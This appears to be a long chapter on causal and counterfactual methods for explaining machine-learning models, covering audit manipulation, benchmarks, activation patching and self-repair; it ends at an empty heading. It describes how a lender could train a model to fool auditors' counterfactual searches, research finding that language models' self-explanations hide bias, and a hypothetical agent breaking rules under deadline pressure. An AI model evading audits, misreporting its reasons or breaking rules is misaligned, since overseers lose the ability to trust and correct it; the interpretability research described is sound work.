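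The whole model has 32 layers and 1,024 heads, so the experiment did not cover interactions between early and late heads. Although the model is small by current standards, it also has about 459,000 ordinary neurons, which form 105 billion pairs, and 8 billion parameters.

The gap is narrower for inputs. Many prompts are no longer than a thousand words, and a reviewer can handle a longer one by treating each sentence or paragraph as a single input. But the result explains only the model's response to that prompt, and a new prompt requires thousands of new runs.

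## Experiments that change the input

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes explaining a decision by giving a small change to the input that would have changed it. The paper calls this a counterfactual explanation. For example, a bank could tell a loan applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000 a year and would have accepted her if she earned £45,000. She can use this to check her file for errors, challenge the refusal or decide what to do before applying again, and she doesn't need to know how the model works.

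### Searching for the smallest change

To find the change, a computer adjusts an altered form x′ to make this quantity as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original form, x′ is the altered form, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how far apart the two forms are. The first term moves the score towards the target, and the second keeps the changes small. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and the computer raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

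A pound of income and a year of employment aren't comparable, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which means that half of all applicants lie within this distance of the median.

Suppose a bank lends to applicants whose income minus five times their debts is at least £15,000. One applicant earns £30,000 and owes £6,000, so her total is zero. The MAD is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debts. She would get the loan if she earned £45,000 or if she owed £3,000, and each change is a distance of 1.5. Combinations of the two changes that just reach £15,000, such as earning £37,500 and owing £4,500, are also at a distance of 1.5. The formula therefore has no single answer, and the bank could truthfully give her any of these answers.

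The answer also depends on the other applicants, even when this applicant and the bank's rule stay the same. If debts varied less, with a MAD of £1,500, paying off £3,000 would count as a distance of 2, and a higher income would become the single nearest answer.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the problem with a small neural network they had trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured distance as the sum of squared differences, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. It also gave students fractional or negative values for race, which the data record as 0 or 1. After they allowed only 0 and 1 for race and divided the changes by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the search changed only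 that student's exam score, from 18.3 to 34.9.

In Wachter and colleagues' five examples, the counterfactuals for both Black students included changing their race to white, while those for the three white students left race unchanged. A counterfactual explanation that changes race therefore shows that the prediction depended on it, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. An auditor who read only the white students' explanations would have missed the bias. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is generally better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

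When many different changes to an application would reverse the decision, one remedy is to show the applicant several of them, because the smallest change may involve something she can't alter. Running the search from different random starting points can find these alternatives. This helps her, but somebody still has to choose which ones to show, and a bank may prefer those that embarrass it least.

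The search also treats the inputs as independent. That is reasonable for finding a mistake in the file, but less so for giving career advice.

### A model built to pass an audit

An auditor might check a lender's fairness by using these explanations to compare how far refused men and refused women are from approval. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues show in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) how a dishonest lender could pass this check while favouring one group.

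The trick exploits the way many programs search. They start at the applicant's own form and move step by step in whichever direction improves the formula's score. They can stop at a solution that scores better than everything close to it, even though another solution is much nearer to the applicant's form. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks so that a search from the real form would stop at a distant solution, while a search from a slightly altered form would find a near one. In their loan illustration, the alteration changed a man's age by half a year in either direction. The lender makes this alteration only for the people it wants to help.

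One network predicted violent crime in American communities from 99 features. With Wachter's search, majority-Black communities were an average distance of 35.7 from a low-risk prediction, and other communities 35.3, so the model looked fair. When Slack and colleagues applied the small alteration to the other communities, their average distance fell to 1.8. The manipulated network was 80.9 percent accurate, compared with 81.2 percent for one trained normally. Across four search programs and two datasets, the alteration cut the distance by a factor of 1.8 to 20.

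The disguise was less effective with a program called DiCE. The two groups' average distances in the crime data were 49.6 and 42.6, a gap that an auditor might question.

Slack and colleagues measured the shorter distances from the original data, not the altered data, so the near solution already existed and the auditor's search had missed it. A search guaranteed to find the nearest solution would have exposed this particular trick, and Slack and colleagues call for methods with such guarantees. But guaranteeing the nearest solution takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

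Slack and colleagues also tested simpler defences. Starting Wachter's search from a randomly disturbed copy of the data reduced the advantage to a factor of 1.2, and a network trained to beat this defence was only 75 percent accurate. Letting the search change fewer features also helped, as did using a network with a quarter of the parameters, though the smaller network's accuracy fell from 80 to 72 percent. The lender has to know which search program the auditor will use, but they think this is realistic because regulators often publish their tests.

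### Scores from past decisions

An outside auditor may have records of a model's decisions but no way to run it. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system for this situation. LEWIS estimates probabilities of necessity and sufficiency from the recorded inputs and outputs and a causal graph, which is a diagram of which attributes influence which.

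The main example uses records from a German bank. An applicant named Irrfan gets a loan, and his credit history has a necessity score of 53 percent, meaning that he would have had a 53 percent chance of being refused if it had been worse. Maeve, who doesn't get a loan, has a sufficiency score of 28 percent for the loan's purpose, meaning that she would have had a 28 percent chance of approval if she had wanted the money for furniture.

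LEWIS gives these percentages because it estimates what would happen to applicants like Irrfan if their credit histories were worse, and their other circumstances might then differ too. If LEWIS only edited Irrfan's form, a deterministic model would either approve or refuse it.

The calculation resembles the adjustment for difficult tasks. If a good credit history never turns an approval into a refusal, and C is a confounder such as age, then the necessity score of a good history is

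[Σ_c P(refused | poor history, C=c) · P(C=c | good history) − P(refused | good history)] / P(approved | good history)

Suppose the bank refuses 20 percent of applicants with good histories, and 75 percent of all applicants with good histories are over 40. Among applicants with poor histories, it refuses 50 percent of those over 40 and 70 percent of younger ones. If the applicants with good histories had poor ones instead, the bank would refuse 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% = 55 percent of them. A poor history would therefore raise their refusal rate by 35 percentage points. Since the bank approves 80 percent of these applicants, the score is 35/80, or about 44 percent.

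If the assumption that a better history never hurts is false, the data give only a range for the score. When an attribute has several possible values, LEWIS compares them in pairs and reports the highest score. This favours attributes with many values, because they have more chances to produce a high score.

In the German records, the applicant's credit history and the balance of their current account had almost perfect sufficiency scores across the population. All the attributes had low necessity scores because, according to Galhotra and colleagues, several attributes favour a good credit rating at once, so making one of them worse rarely reverses an approval. This is another case of overdetermination, and an auditor who looked only at necessity scores would conclude that none of the attributes matters much.

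LEWIS can also recommend changes to a refused applicant. It searches for the easiest set of changes whose sufficiency score reaches a chosen level, such as 90 percent. In a test on 1,000 invented applicants, it always found that set. With 100 attributes that could change, it took about eight seconds.

### How well the scores have held up

Galhotra and colleagues compared LEWIS with SHAP and with LIME, a tool that fits a simple formula to a model's outputs around one case. Nobody knows the right scores on real data, so they judged the rankings by intuition and earlier research. For one German applicant, LEWIS ranked age higher than the other tools did. Galhotra and colleagues consider this correct because older people have usually had more time to build up savings and a credit history. The argument is plausible, but it relies on the same causal assumptions as the graph given to LEWIS.

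A test on 10,000 invented applicants is stronger evidence, because Galhotra and colleagues wrote the equations behind the data and could calculate the true scores. LEWIS's estimates were close to them. SHAP scored age and sex near zero, because in these equations both affect the decision only through the account balance and savings. SHAP had correctly reported the direct influences, but Galhotra and colleagues treat its scores as a failure to capture causal effects. This is the same dispute over Shapley values as before.

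In *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, Anadiotis, an independent reviewer, re-ran the LEWIS experiments and reproduced most of the results in full. A few numbers differed, but this didn't affect the conclusions. Anadiotis used the original scripts and data, so the report confirms that the code produces the published results but doesn't test LEWIS on new data or with a different causal graph.

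The graph determines what LEWIS adjusts for. In the example above, suppose the graph leaves out age, and only 25 percent of applicants with poor histories are over 40. The bank refuses 65 percent of applicants with poor histories, so the score becomes (65 − 20)/80, or 56 percent instead of 44. A graph can also make LEWIS adjust for too much. If a good credit history helps people to save, and the graph wrongly treats savings as a confounder, the adjustment removes the part of the effect that works through savings.

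Galhotra and colleagues say that the graph need not be perfect to be useful, and that their scores withstand slight violations of the assumptions. In their experiment, they made the effect of age on the prediction non-monotonic, so that being older sometimes hurt. This violates one of their assumptions, but not the assumption that the graph is correct. The estimates stayed within 5 percent of the truth when a measure of the violation, which runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.25. They did not report a test with a missing or reversed arrow in the graph.

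When a user supplies no graph, LEWIS assumes that there are no confounders. The necessity score then reduces to the attributable fraction from a raw comparison, which would be 56 percent in the example. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that this is a causal quantity only if the assumptions hold, and reply that rival tools also rely on causal assumptions, often unstated ones. That is a good reason not to prefer the rival tools, but it doesn't help an auditor determine whether 56 percent is right.

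### From attributes to documents

LEWIS can score a set of attributes that the user picks, but its main output ranks individual attributes. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, search for the sets instead. Their program tries simple conditions before complicated ones and keeps those that produce the outcome with at least a chosen probability. It drops any condition that only adds requirements to one it has already kept. It then reports the share of cases with that outcome that the remaining conditions cover.

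For instance, a bank might refuse 95 percent of people who have both a low income and a short credit history, and 97 percent of people who recently defaulted on a loan. If these two conditions cover 80 percent of refusals, the reviewer knows that the explanation doesn't account for the other 20 percent. If she raises the minimum refusal rate for a condition from 90 to 96 percent, the first condition no longer qualifies, and the explanation covers fewer refusals.

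Watson and colleagues define "sufficiency" as the probability of the outcome given the condition, and "necessity" as the share of cases with the outcome that meet the condition. These are ordinary conditional probabilities, unlike Tian and Pearl's definitions, and they describe causes only if the reviewer generates the cases by intervention. Watson and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage and find it odd that Galhotra and colleagues dismiss non-causal uses as misleading. Their own program puts completeness before speed, which they think is feasible with a moderate number of inputs.

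Wachter and colleagues describe an earlier method for documents, by David Martens and Foster Provost, which looks for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website as "adult". A web page may contain a thousand different words, which is far too many to test every combination.

Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word and applies the label when the total is above 10. One page has a total of 14, and its three heaviest words weigh 2, 1.5 and 1. Removing all three lowers the total to 9.5, so the page loses the label, but removing any one or two words would not be enough. Because the weights add up, removing the heaviest words first always finds the smallest set, without trying all 166 million sets of three. The same shortcut works for a model whose input is a record of which websites a person has visited, even if the record covers many thousands of sites.

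A list of important words would also put the word with the most weight first, but it wouldn't show that removing that word alone leaves the label unchanged, or that removing three words is enough to change it.

The shortcut can fail when words interact. If a page contains two words and either is enough for the label, nothing indicates which one the search should remove first. Wachter and colleagues point out that the word-removal method also doesn't easily extend to adding words, or to quantities such as income.

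For image classifiers, the smallest change that produces a different answer is often useless as an explanation. A search like Wachter's can change the answer by altering many pixels so slightly that a person can barely see the difference. Researchers already knew these alterations as adversarial perturbations and used them to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images fall just outside the range of real images. They conclude that an altered input has to be possible as well as close to the original, and that counterfactual explanations of images won't be reliable until researchers can better describe what real images are like.

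### Changing one idea in a text

The meaning of a text rarely depends on a single word. A CV, for example, can reveal a candidate's gender through her name, pronouns and school. Researchers therefore try to change a concept, such as gender or work experience, wherever it appears while keeping the rest of the text the same.

It is hard to check whether an explanation method correctly estimates a concept's effect on a model's output. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to do so back to CEBaB, a 2022 collection of restaurant reviews. People rewrote the reviews to change one of four concepts, and the difference in a model's output between the two versions served as the true effect of that concept. Many popular explanation methods estimated these effects no better than a simple method that compared similar reviews. In 2023, Gat and colleagues had a language model do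 the rewriting, and its edits gave better estimates than comparing similar reviews did.

Toker and colleagues suspected that this test rewarded imitation. Human annotators and language models both change as few words as possible, so their edits agree. That agreement doesn't establish that either edit shows how the text would have read if the concept had been different.

Their benchmark, LIBERTy, avoids human rewriting by generating the original texts from a known causal model. Its three collections are interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts and personal statements by job applicants. Each text is about 300 to 350 words long and expresses at least eight concepts. To create a personal statement, a program first draws the applicant's characteristics from equations in which, for example, gender influences education. It then picks a "persona" with motivations and skills,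 and a template taken from a real statement. OpenAI's GPT-4o uses the characteristics, persona and template to write the statement at temperature zero.

To create the counterfactual, the program keeps the template, the persona and the random numbers from the equations. It sets one concept to a new value, recalculates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. Changing an applicant's gender may therefore change their education too. Toker and colleagues made 3,247 pairs of texts this way and used them to test explanations of five models.

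| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct ordering (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with similarity learned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44–0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity | 0.49–0.51 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The matching methods search existing texts for one that has the new value of the concept but is otherwise similar to the original, then compare the model's outputs for the original and the match. The error is the distance between the estimated effect and the true one. The ordering score is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has more effect on the probability of an answer. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the language model's edits did no better than guessing.

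Toker and colleagues conclude that the edits reflect the language model's assumptions rather than the mechanism that produced the texts. Their best instructions allowed related concepts to change along with the chosen one, but the model didn't have the equations, so it had no way to calculate how much an applicant's education should change with her gender. The matching methods had an easier task, because the texts they searched came from the same equations, templates and writer as the correct answers. Matches among real CVs might not be as good.

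The two benchmarks also measure different things. CEBaB's annotators changed one concept in a finished text, which suits a reviewer who wants to know how the model responds to the text itself. LIBERTy's counterfactuals include indirect effects, which matter to someone asking how an applicant's gender affects her chances overall. LIBERTy's poor result for edited texts is evidence against using them to estimate overall effects, but not against using them to test how a model responds to the text itself.

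The pairs also show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues measure this by adding up the changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. When they changed gender in the personal statements, the total was 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for a smaller model they had trained on the task. They report that general-purpose language models react less to demographic concepts, and suggest that developers trained them to. But in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than any of the other four models, with a total of 0.72.

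### Edits that change more than intended

An edit can make a text contradict itself. If a reviewer changes "two years of experience" to "twenty years" in a CV that also says the applicant has just left university, the model may respond to the contradiction rather than the experience. If the reviewer also moves the graduation date back to fit, the edit changes the applicant's apparent age as well as their experience.

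Rewriting the whole text can change more than the intended concept. Toker and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose its words partly at random, changing one concept often produced an entirely new story. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the template and persona keeps the two versions closer. Other things can still change, because a model that always gives the same text for the same instructions may give a very different text for slightly different ones. People who checked the LIBERTy pairs judged them to be realistic variants of each other, which is reassuring about the meaning but doesn't rule out unintended changes in wording.

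The comparison with paraphrases that Yang and colleagues proposed is a useful check. The reviewer can also word the change to the concept in several ways. If an effect appears with only one wording, it was probably caused by that wording rather than by the concept.

Removing a concept is no safer than replacing it. A CV with no name or pronouns is unusual, and their absence may itself affect the model's output. The model may also infer the applicant's gender from the rest of the CV, even if the reviewer cannot.

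### Comparing explanations with behaviour

Language models can also explain their own answers, and changing the input is a way to check whether the explanations are true. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders but kept the ages, skills and personalities the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. If gender had made no difference, the model would still have preferred the 26-year-old.

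Swapping the candidates' genders raised the older candidate's chances by 44 percentage points, but the model's explanations never mentioned gender. They cited age in 62 percent of cases before the swap and 72 percent after it, and traits or skills in more than 80 percent. Matton and colleagues didn't report a paraphrase check for this example. But the model preferred whichever candidate was the woman, and random sensitivity to wording would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

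To test many questions, they use a second language model. It lists the concepts in each question, suggests other values for them and writes the edited versions. The effect of a concept C on the answer to question x is

effect(C) = average over new values c′ of D_KL( P(answer | x with C=c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For the nurse question, it is about 0.42 when the swap is the only new value. The divergence measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a model that favoured men to the same degree would get the same figure.

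The second model also reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as an influence. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between these rates and the measured effects. A model scores well if its explanations more often mention the concepts with larger effects.

A correlation can be high even when the explanations rarely mention any of the concepts that influence the model. If three concepts have effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the explanations mention them in 1, 2 and 3 percent of cases, the correlation is perfect. This is a reason to look at the individual concepts as well as the score, as Matton and colleagues recommend. Someone who knows that a model's explanations hide the effect of gender can avoid using the model to compare men with women, whereas a low score is only a general reason to be careful.

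Each concept requires many runs, so the method combines information from similar concepts across all the questions. It assumes that if gender matters in one hiring question, it probably matters by a similar amount in others, though not always in the same direction. This makes estimates from small samples more reliable, but it also pulls the estimates for unusual questions towards the average. If gender had an exceptional effect in one question, that effect would look more ordinary than it was.

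Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, they found that some explanations hid the influence of bias and others hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these findings are a better guide to what the method can detect than to how current models behave.

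### Resampling written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also an input, since the model reads what it has written so far as it continues. A reviewer can therefore change a sentence in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

A sentence that someone else wrote may not affect the model the way its own would, as with the doubt inserted in the blackmail scenario from *Thought Branches*. Resampling avoids this by having the model write the replacement. The reviewer keeps the reasoning up to a certain point, deletes the rest, and has the model continue from there many times, sampling anew each time.

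Suppose an agent breaks a rule after writing "The deadline matters more than the procedure" as the fourth sentence of its reasoning. A reviewer keeps the first four sentences and has the agent finish the task 100 times. It breaks the rule 60 times. She then keeps only the first three sentences and has the agent finish the task another 100 times, and it breaks the rule 40 times. The fourth sentence seems to raise the rate of rule-breaking by 20 percentage points.

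But in half of the second group, the agent may have written the same thing in other words. If those 50 runs also have a violation rate of 60 percent, they account for 30 of the 40 violations, and the other 50 runs have only 10, a rate of 20 percent. The original sentence then raises the violation rate by 40 percentage points compared with sentences that say something different. The size of the effect therefore depends on someone's judgment about which sentences mean the same thing.

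The reviewer can sort the runs by what the agent wrote without the confounding that can affect logs in which nobody assigned the treatment, because every run begins with the same text. Only the random draw determines which fourth sentence the agent writes, and the draws for the later sentences are independent of it. The agent's tendency to hurry can't be a confounder, since it is the same in every run. This reasoning would not hold if the reviewer compared runs with different first sentences.

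Replacing the fourth sentence may change little even if the remark about the deadline was important, because the agent may make the same remark two sentences later. To rule this out, the reviewer would have to discard or resample every continuation in which the idea returns, which becomes harder as the reasoning gets longer. Discarding runs because of something the agent wrote later also brings back the risk of confounding, since the sentences in between may have influenced both the remark and the violation.

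A large effect also doesn't mean that the sentence describes why the agent acted. "Let me check the second file" doesn't mention breaking a rule, but it might raise the violation rate because it leads the agent to open a file that contains a misleading instruction. Someone who only read the reasoning would probably pick out the remark about the deadline instead.

Resampling also requires many runs: to explain a single piece of reasoning, the reviewer needs about 5,000 if she tests 50 sentences with 100 continuations each. Even then, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups of 100. She can reduce the number of runs by first testing every tenth sentence to find where the violation rate rises, then testing the sentences around that point. This works if the rate rises once and stays high, but she would miss a rise and fall between two tested sentences.

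## Experiments that change internal components

A reviewer with access to a network's internals can keep the prompt the same and change a value inside the network. The usual method is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the one the same part of the network had in another run. This is a controlled experiment on the network itself, but other parts may respond to the change and hide what the patched part was doing.

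### Swapping one value

Mueller explains the method with a point of grammar. After "The manager", a language model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The managers" it should prefer "are". To find out whether a particular component (a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer) carries the information that the subject is plural, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activation, meaning the number or numbers it outputs.
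2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the score for "are" minus the score for "is".
3. Run the model on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one and let the model compute everything after it as usual.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a language model converts into probabilities. Suppose the difference is −4 after "The manager" and 4 after "The managers". If the swap moves it from −4 to −1, changing that one component produces 3 of the 8 points of difference between the two prompts. This is an indirect effect, as in the salary example, because the prompt stays the same while one component that it influences takes the value from the other prompt.

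The choice of the other prompt limits which components the swap can identify. A component that makes the model expect a verb would have the same activation after both prompts, so swapping it would change nothing, even if the model couldn't produce "is" without it. When there is no suitable second prompt, researchers often set the component's activation to zero, to its average over ordinary text, or to its value from an unrelated prompt.

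### Removing a component and inserting it

The researcher can run the swap in either direction. To test whether the model needs the singular information in that component, she can start from "The manager", overwrite the component with its plural value, and see whether the model stops preferring "is". To test whether that information is enough to produce "is", she can start from "The managers", put in the singular value, and see whether "is" appears.

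The two tests can disagree about the same component. Suppose two components each send 5 units of a "singular" signal to a later component, whose output depends on the total.

| How the later component responds | Both active | One removed | Neither active | One inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the total | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Passes on the total, up to a ceiling of 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Passes on the total only if it is at least 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

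In the top row, removing a component changes the output by 5, and so does inserting one. With the ceiling, removing a component changes the output by only 1, so a researcher who only removes components may dismiss both as unimportant. With the threshold, inserting a component has no effect, but removing one reduces the output to zero.

Mueller therefore recommends doing both, including forcing a component to a high value when it would otherwise be inactive. Even so, these tests will miss some causes. For example, if a behaviour needs any three of six components, removing one from the full set or adding one to an empty set won't change the behaviour.

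### Backup components

In real networks, removing a component often does less damage than its contribution would suggest, even though removal also deprives later parts of something they use. Researchers measure the contribution as a direct effect, which is how much the component's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. They measure the damage as a total effect, which is how much that score changes when they remove the component and let all the later parts respond.

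McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most prompts and layers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, when they overwrote the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more and partly made up the loss. Some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. They named the effect after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They were surprised to find it in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

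Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, credit Wang and colleagues with discovering such backups in a task about names. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". Rushing and Nanda looked for the same thing in ordinary text by removing single attention heads from several models. They measure self-repair as

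self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers ran Pythia-1B, a small research model, on a million tokens and found that, for many attention heads, the rest of the model partly made up for the head's removal. This self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the word better without the head. A reviewer therefore can't correct for self-repair with a fixed factor, such as doubling every effect she measures.

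Some of the repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Before computing its scores, a language model divides its internal values by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so everything that remains gets larger. If the size is S before the removal and S′ after it, and no later component responds,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

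Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5, so a 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30 percent of self-repair.

Later experiments show that real backups exist too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) re-examines the names task in GPT-2 small. As the experimenters removed more of the heads that normally supply the name, the known backup heads contributed more, while randomly chosen heads did not. The experimenters then froze the backups at their values in the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. This reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct name by 0.57 points. The reduction was 0.90 points when they instead froze eight heads picked by the paper's own search, which didn't use information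 about which heads were documented backups.

Freezing the backups is the same step as holding the failed credit check fixed in Alice's case. It shows what the main heads contributed to the original run, which removing those heads alone hides. It doesn't show how the model would behave without the main heads, because the backups could then change their output.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that part of the repair after a head is removed comes from other heads suppressing copied words less. When the experiment removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one at a time, from the model Pythia-410M, the backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the same response, so the backup heads don't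 react simply to the loss of that input. The paper also measures repair in OPT and Llama models, but the amounts aren't directly comparable because the experiments removed a different amount of contribution from each model.

Backup heads are a case of preemption, because the main heads keep the backups from acting. A researcher can find them by removing the components she already knows about and testing the rest again. Overdetermination is harder to detect, because all the causes are active from the start and removing any one of them has no effect. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown overdetermination in a large language model, though other kinds of redundancy were common. The backups in the two experiments from 2026 aren't examples of it, because they contribute more only after other heads are removed.

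### Effects that do not carry along a chain

As with the boulder and the hiker, the first component in a chain may not affect the last, even when each component affects the next. Suppose component A detects a trick phrase in a prompt and adds 3 to the score for a harmful reply, but also activates B, a warning component that subtracts 3. The two effects cancel, so A doesn't change the score.

Removing component B while the phrase is present raises the score for the harmful reply by 3. Removing component A switches B off but leaves that score unchanged, because A's direct effect of 3 and its indirect effect of −3 through B cancel. A reviewer could correctly draw arrows from A to B and from B to the harmless reply, but would be wrong to conclude that deleting A makes the model less safe.

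Mueller takes two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee that if B depends on A and the outcome depends on B, then the outcome depends on A. Every route from A to the outcome must pass through B, and some value of A must produce each value B can take. The example breaks the first condition because A also affects the reply directly. Mueller expects most networks to break both. Many neurons influence B, so A alone can rarely determine its value. The number of routes also multiplies with each layer, so two layers of 1,000 neurons between A and the outcome create a million routes.

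The full set of values that one layer passes to the next can act as a bottleneck, because all the information goes through it. But that set is too large to interpret as a single cause.

Even when researchers measure effects on a continuous scale, component A can strongly affect component B, and B can strongly affect the output, while A has almost no effect on the output. Researchers also tend to keep only the components whose effects exceed some cutoff, which turns the measurements back into a list of causes and non-causes.

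### Values the model would never produce

An experiment can also put a network into a state that no prompt would create. Mueller repeats an example from the researcher Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Replacing each activation with its average moves the pair to the centre of the circle, a combination the rest of the network has never received. If the output changes, it may be because the network has lost the information in those neurons or because it responds oddly to unfamiliar values.

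Setting a component to zero can be worse than replacing its value with one from unrelated text. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Setting its value to zero reduced the overall size of the model's internal values on all of those tokens, while using its value from unrelated text did so on about 91 percent of them. For another head in the same model's last attention layer, setting the output to zero could raise the score of the correct word when the head had been helping to predict it. Only the model's rescaling of its internal values could have caused this.

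Replacement values from real prompts are safer, but they vary from prompt to prompt. McGrath and colleagues took theirs from 15 other prompts because a single one gave noisy results. A value that is normal in its own run can also be abnormal in the run that receives it. After the swap in the grammar example, one component indicates a plural subject while the others still indicate a singular one. Replacing everything in a layer, for every word, would avoid this mismatch, but the rest of the run would then repeat what the model does with the other prompt.

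*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues had warned that a swap can switch on a dormant pathway, which has no role in the model's ordinary behaviour, and so give a false picture of how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the model. They can both be right, because switching on a dormant pathway can change the output without showing what produced the output before the intervention.

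### Three claims about refusal

The refusal example from Joshi and colleagues also shows which other explanations each kind of evidence does not rule out. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, half of which the model refuses. She trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity h in one layer, and it predicts refusals with 95 percent accuracy. P(refusal | h) therefore differs from P(refusal), so refusal is decodable from this layer.

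A researcher who finds information in a layer that predicts a model's refusals can't conclude that the layer computes them. An earlier layer may have detected the word "poison" and passed this on both to the layer she studied and to a different part of the network that triggers the refusal. The earlier detection would then be a confounder, and the model would still refuse if she erased the information from the layer she studied.

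Next, she sets the layer's activity to h̃, a value typical of refused prompts, and the refusal rate rises from 50 to 90 percent. Comparing P(refusal | do(h=h̃)) with P(refusal) shows that the intervention increases refusals on the prompts she tested, but not that she has found the refusal mechanism. Other parts of the network may be able to produce refusals equally well, and the model may normally use one of those.

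Finally, she takes one harmful prompt that got past the safeguards and looks for a change to h that would have made the model refuse it. She finds one and confirms it by rerunning the model with that change. The result applies only to that run. The change may also have worked only because it makes the model refuse everything, which she could check with harmless prompts.

A related technique, steering, adds a fixed pattern v to the model's internal activity h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. If refusals rise steadily with α, adding v is a way to control them. But v may also change the model's politeness or how readily it discusses medicine, and the model may not use v when nobody adds it. The same caution applies when researchers steer a model to suppress its awareness of being tested. The case that the model itself relies on v would be stronger if v also worked on other kinds of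 prompts and affected little besides refusal.

Joshi and colleagues want every study to name the quantity it is trying to measure and the class of interventions that would measure it. The claim "Layer 12 controls refusal" does neither. A better version would be "the average change in the refusal rate on these 500 harmful prompts when we replace the activity of layer 12 with its value from a matched harmless prompt and let later layers respond". Changing any part of this description can change the result. For example, freezing the later layers would prevent them from compensating for the change, while replacing layer 12's activity with zeros could also change the scale of the model's internal values.

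They also want studies to state which explanations the evidence can't tell apart. For example, a researcher can't separate refusal from caution inside a network if the two always change together in her prompts.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Some researchers propose an explanation of the whole computation and test it against the standard of causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its steps correspond to parts of the network, and changing a step has the same effect as changing the corresponding part. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. The Stanford AI Lab works through a test of such a network with the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 4, 5, 6. In the second run, the first two numbers sum to 9. If a researcher copies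 the activity that supposedly holds this sum into the first run, the output should change from 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. If that activity instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A network that adds perfectly can still get a low score if it uses a different method from the algorithm.

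Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not every". A network based on the language model BERT got 88 percent of new examples right, and its internal activity partly matched the logical steps that had generated the correct answers. An older type of network got 46 percent right and showed no such match. This supports the method, because the test distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

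### More than one explanation fits

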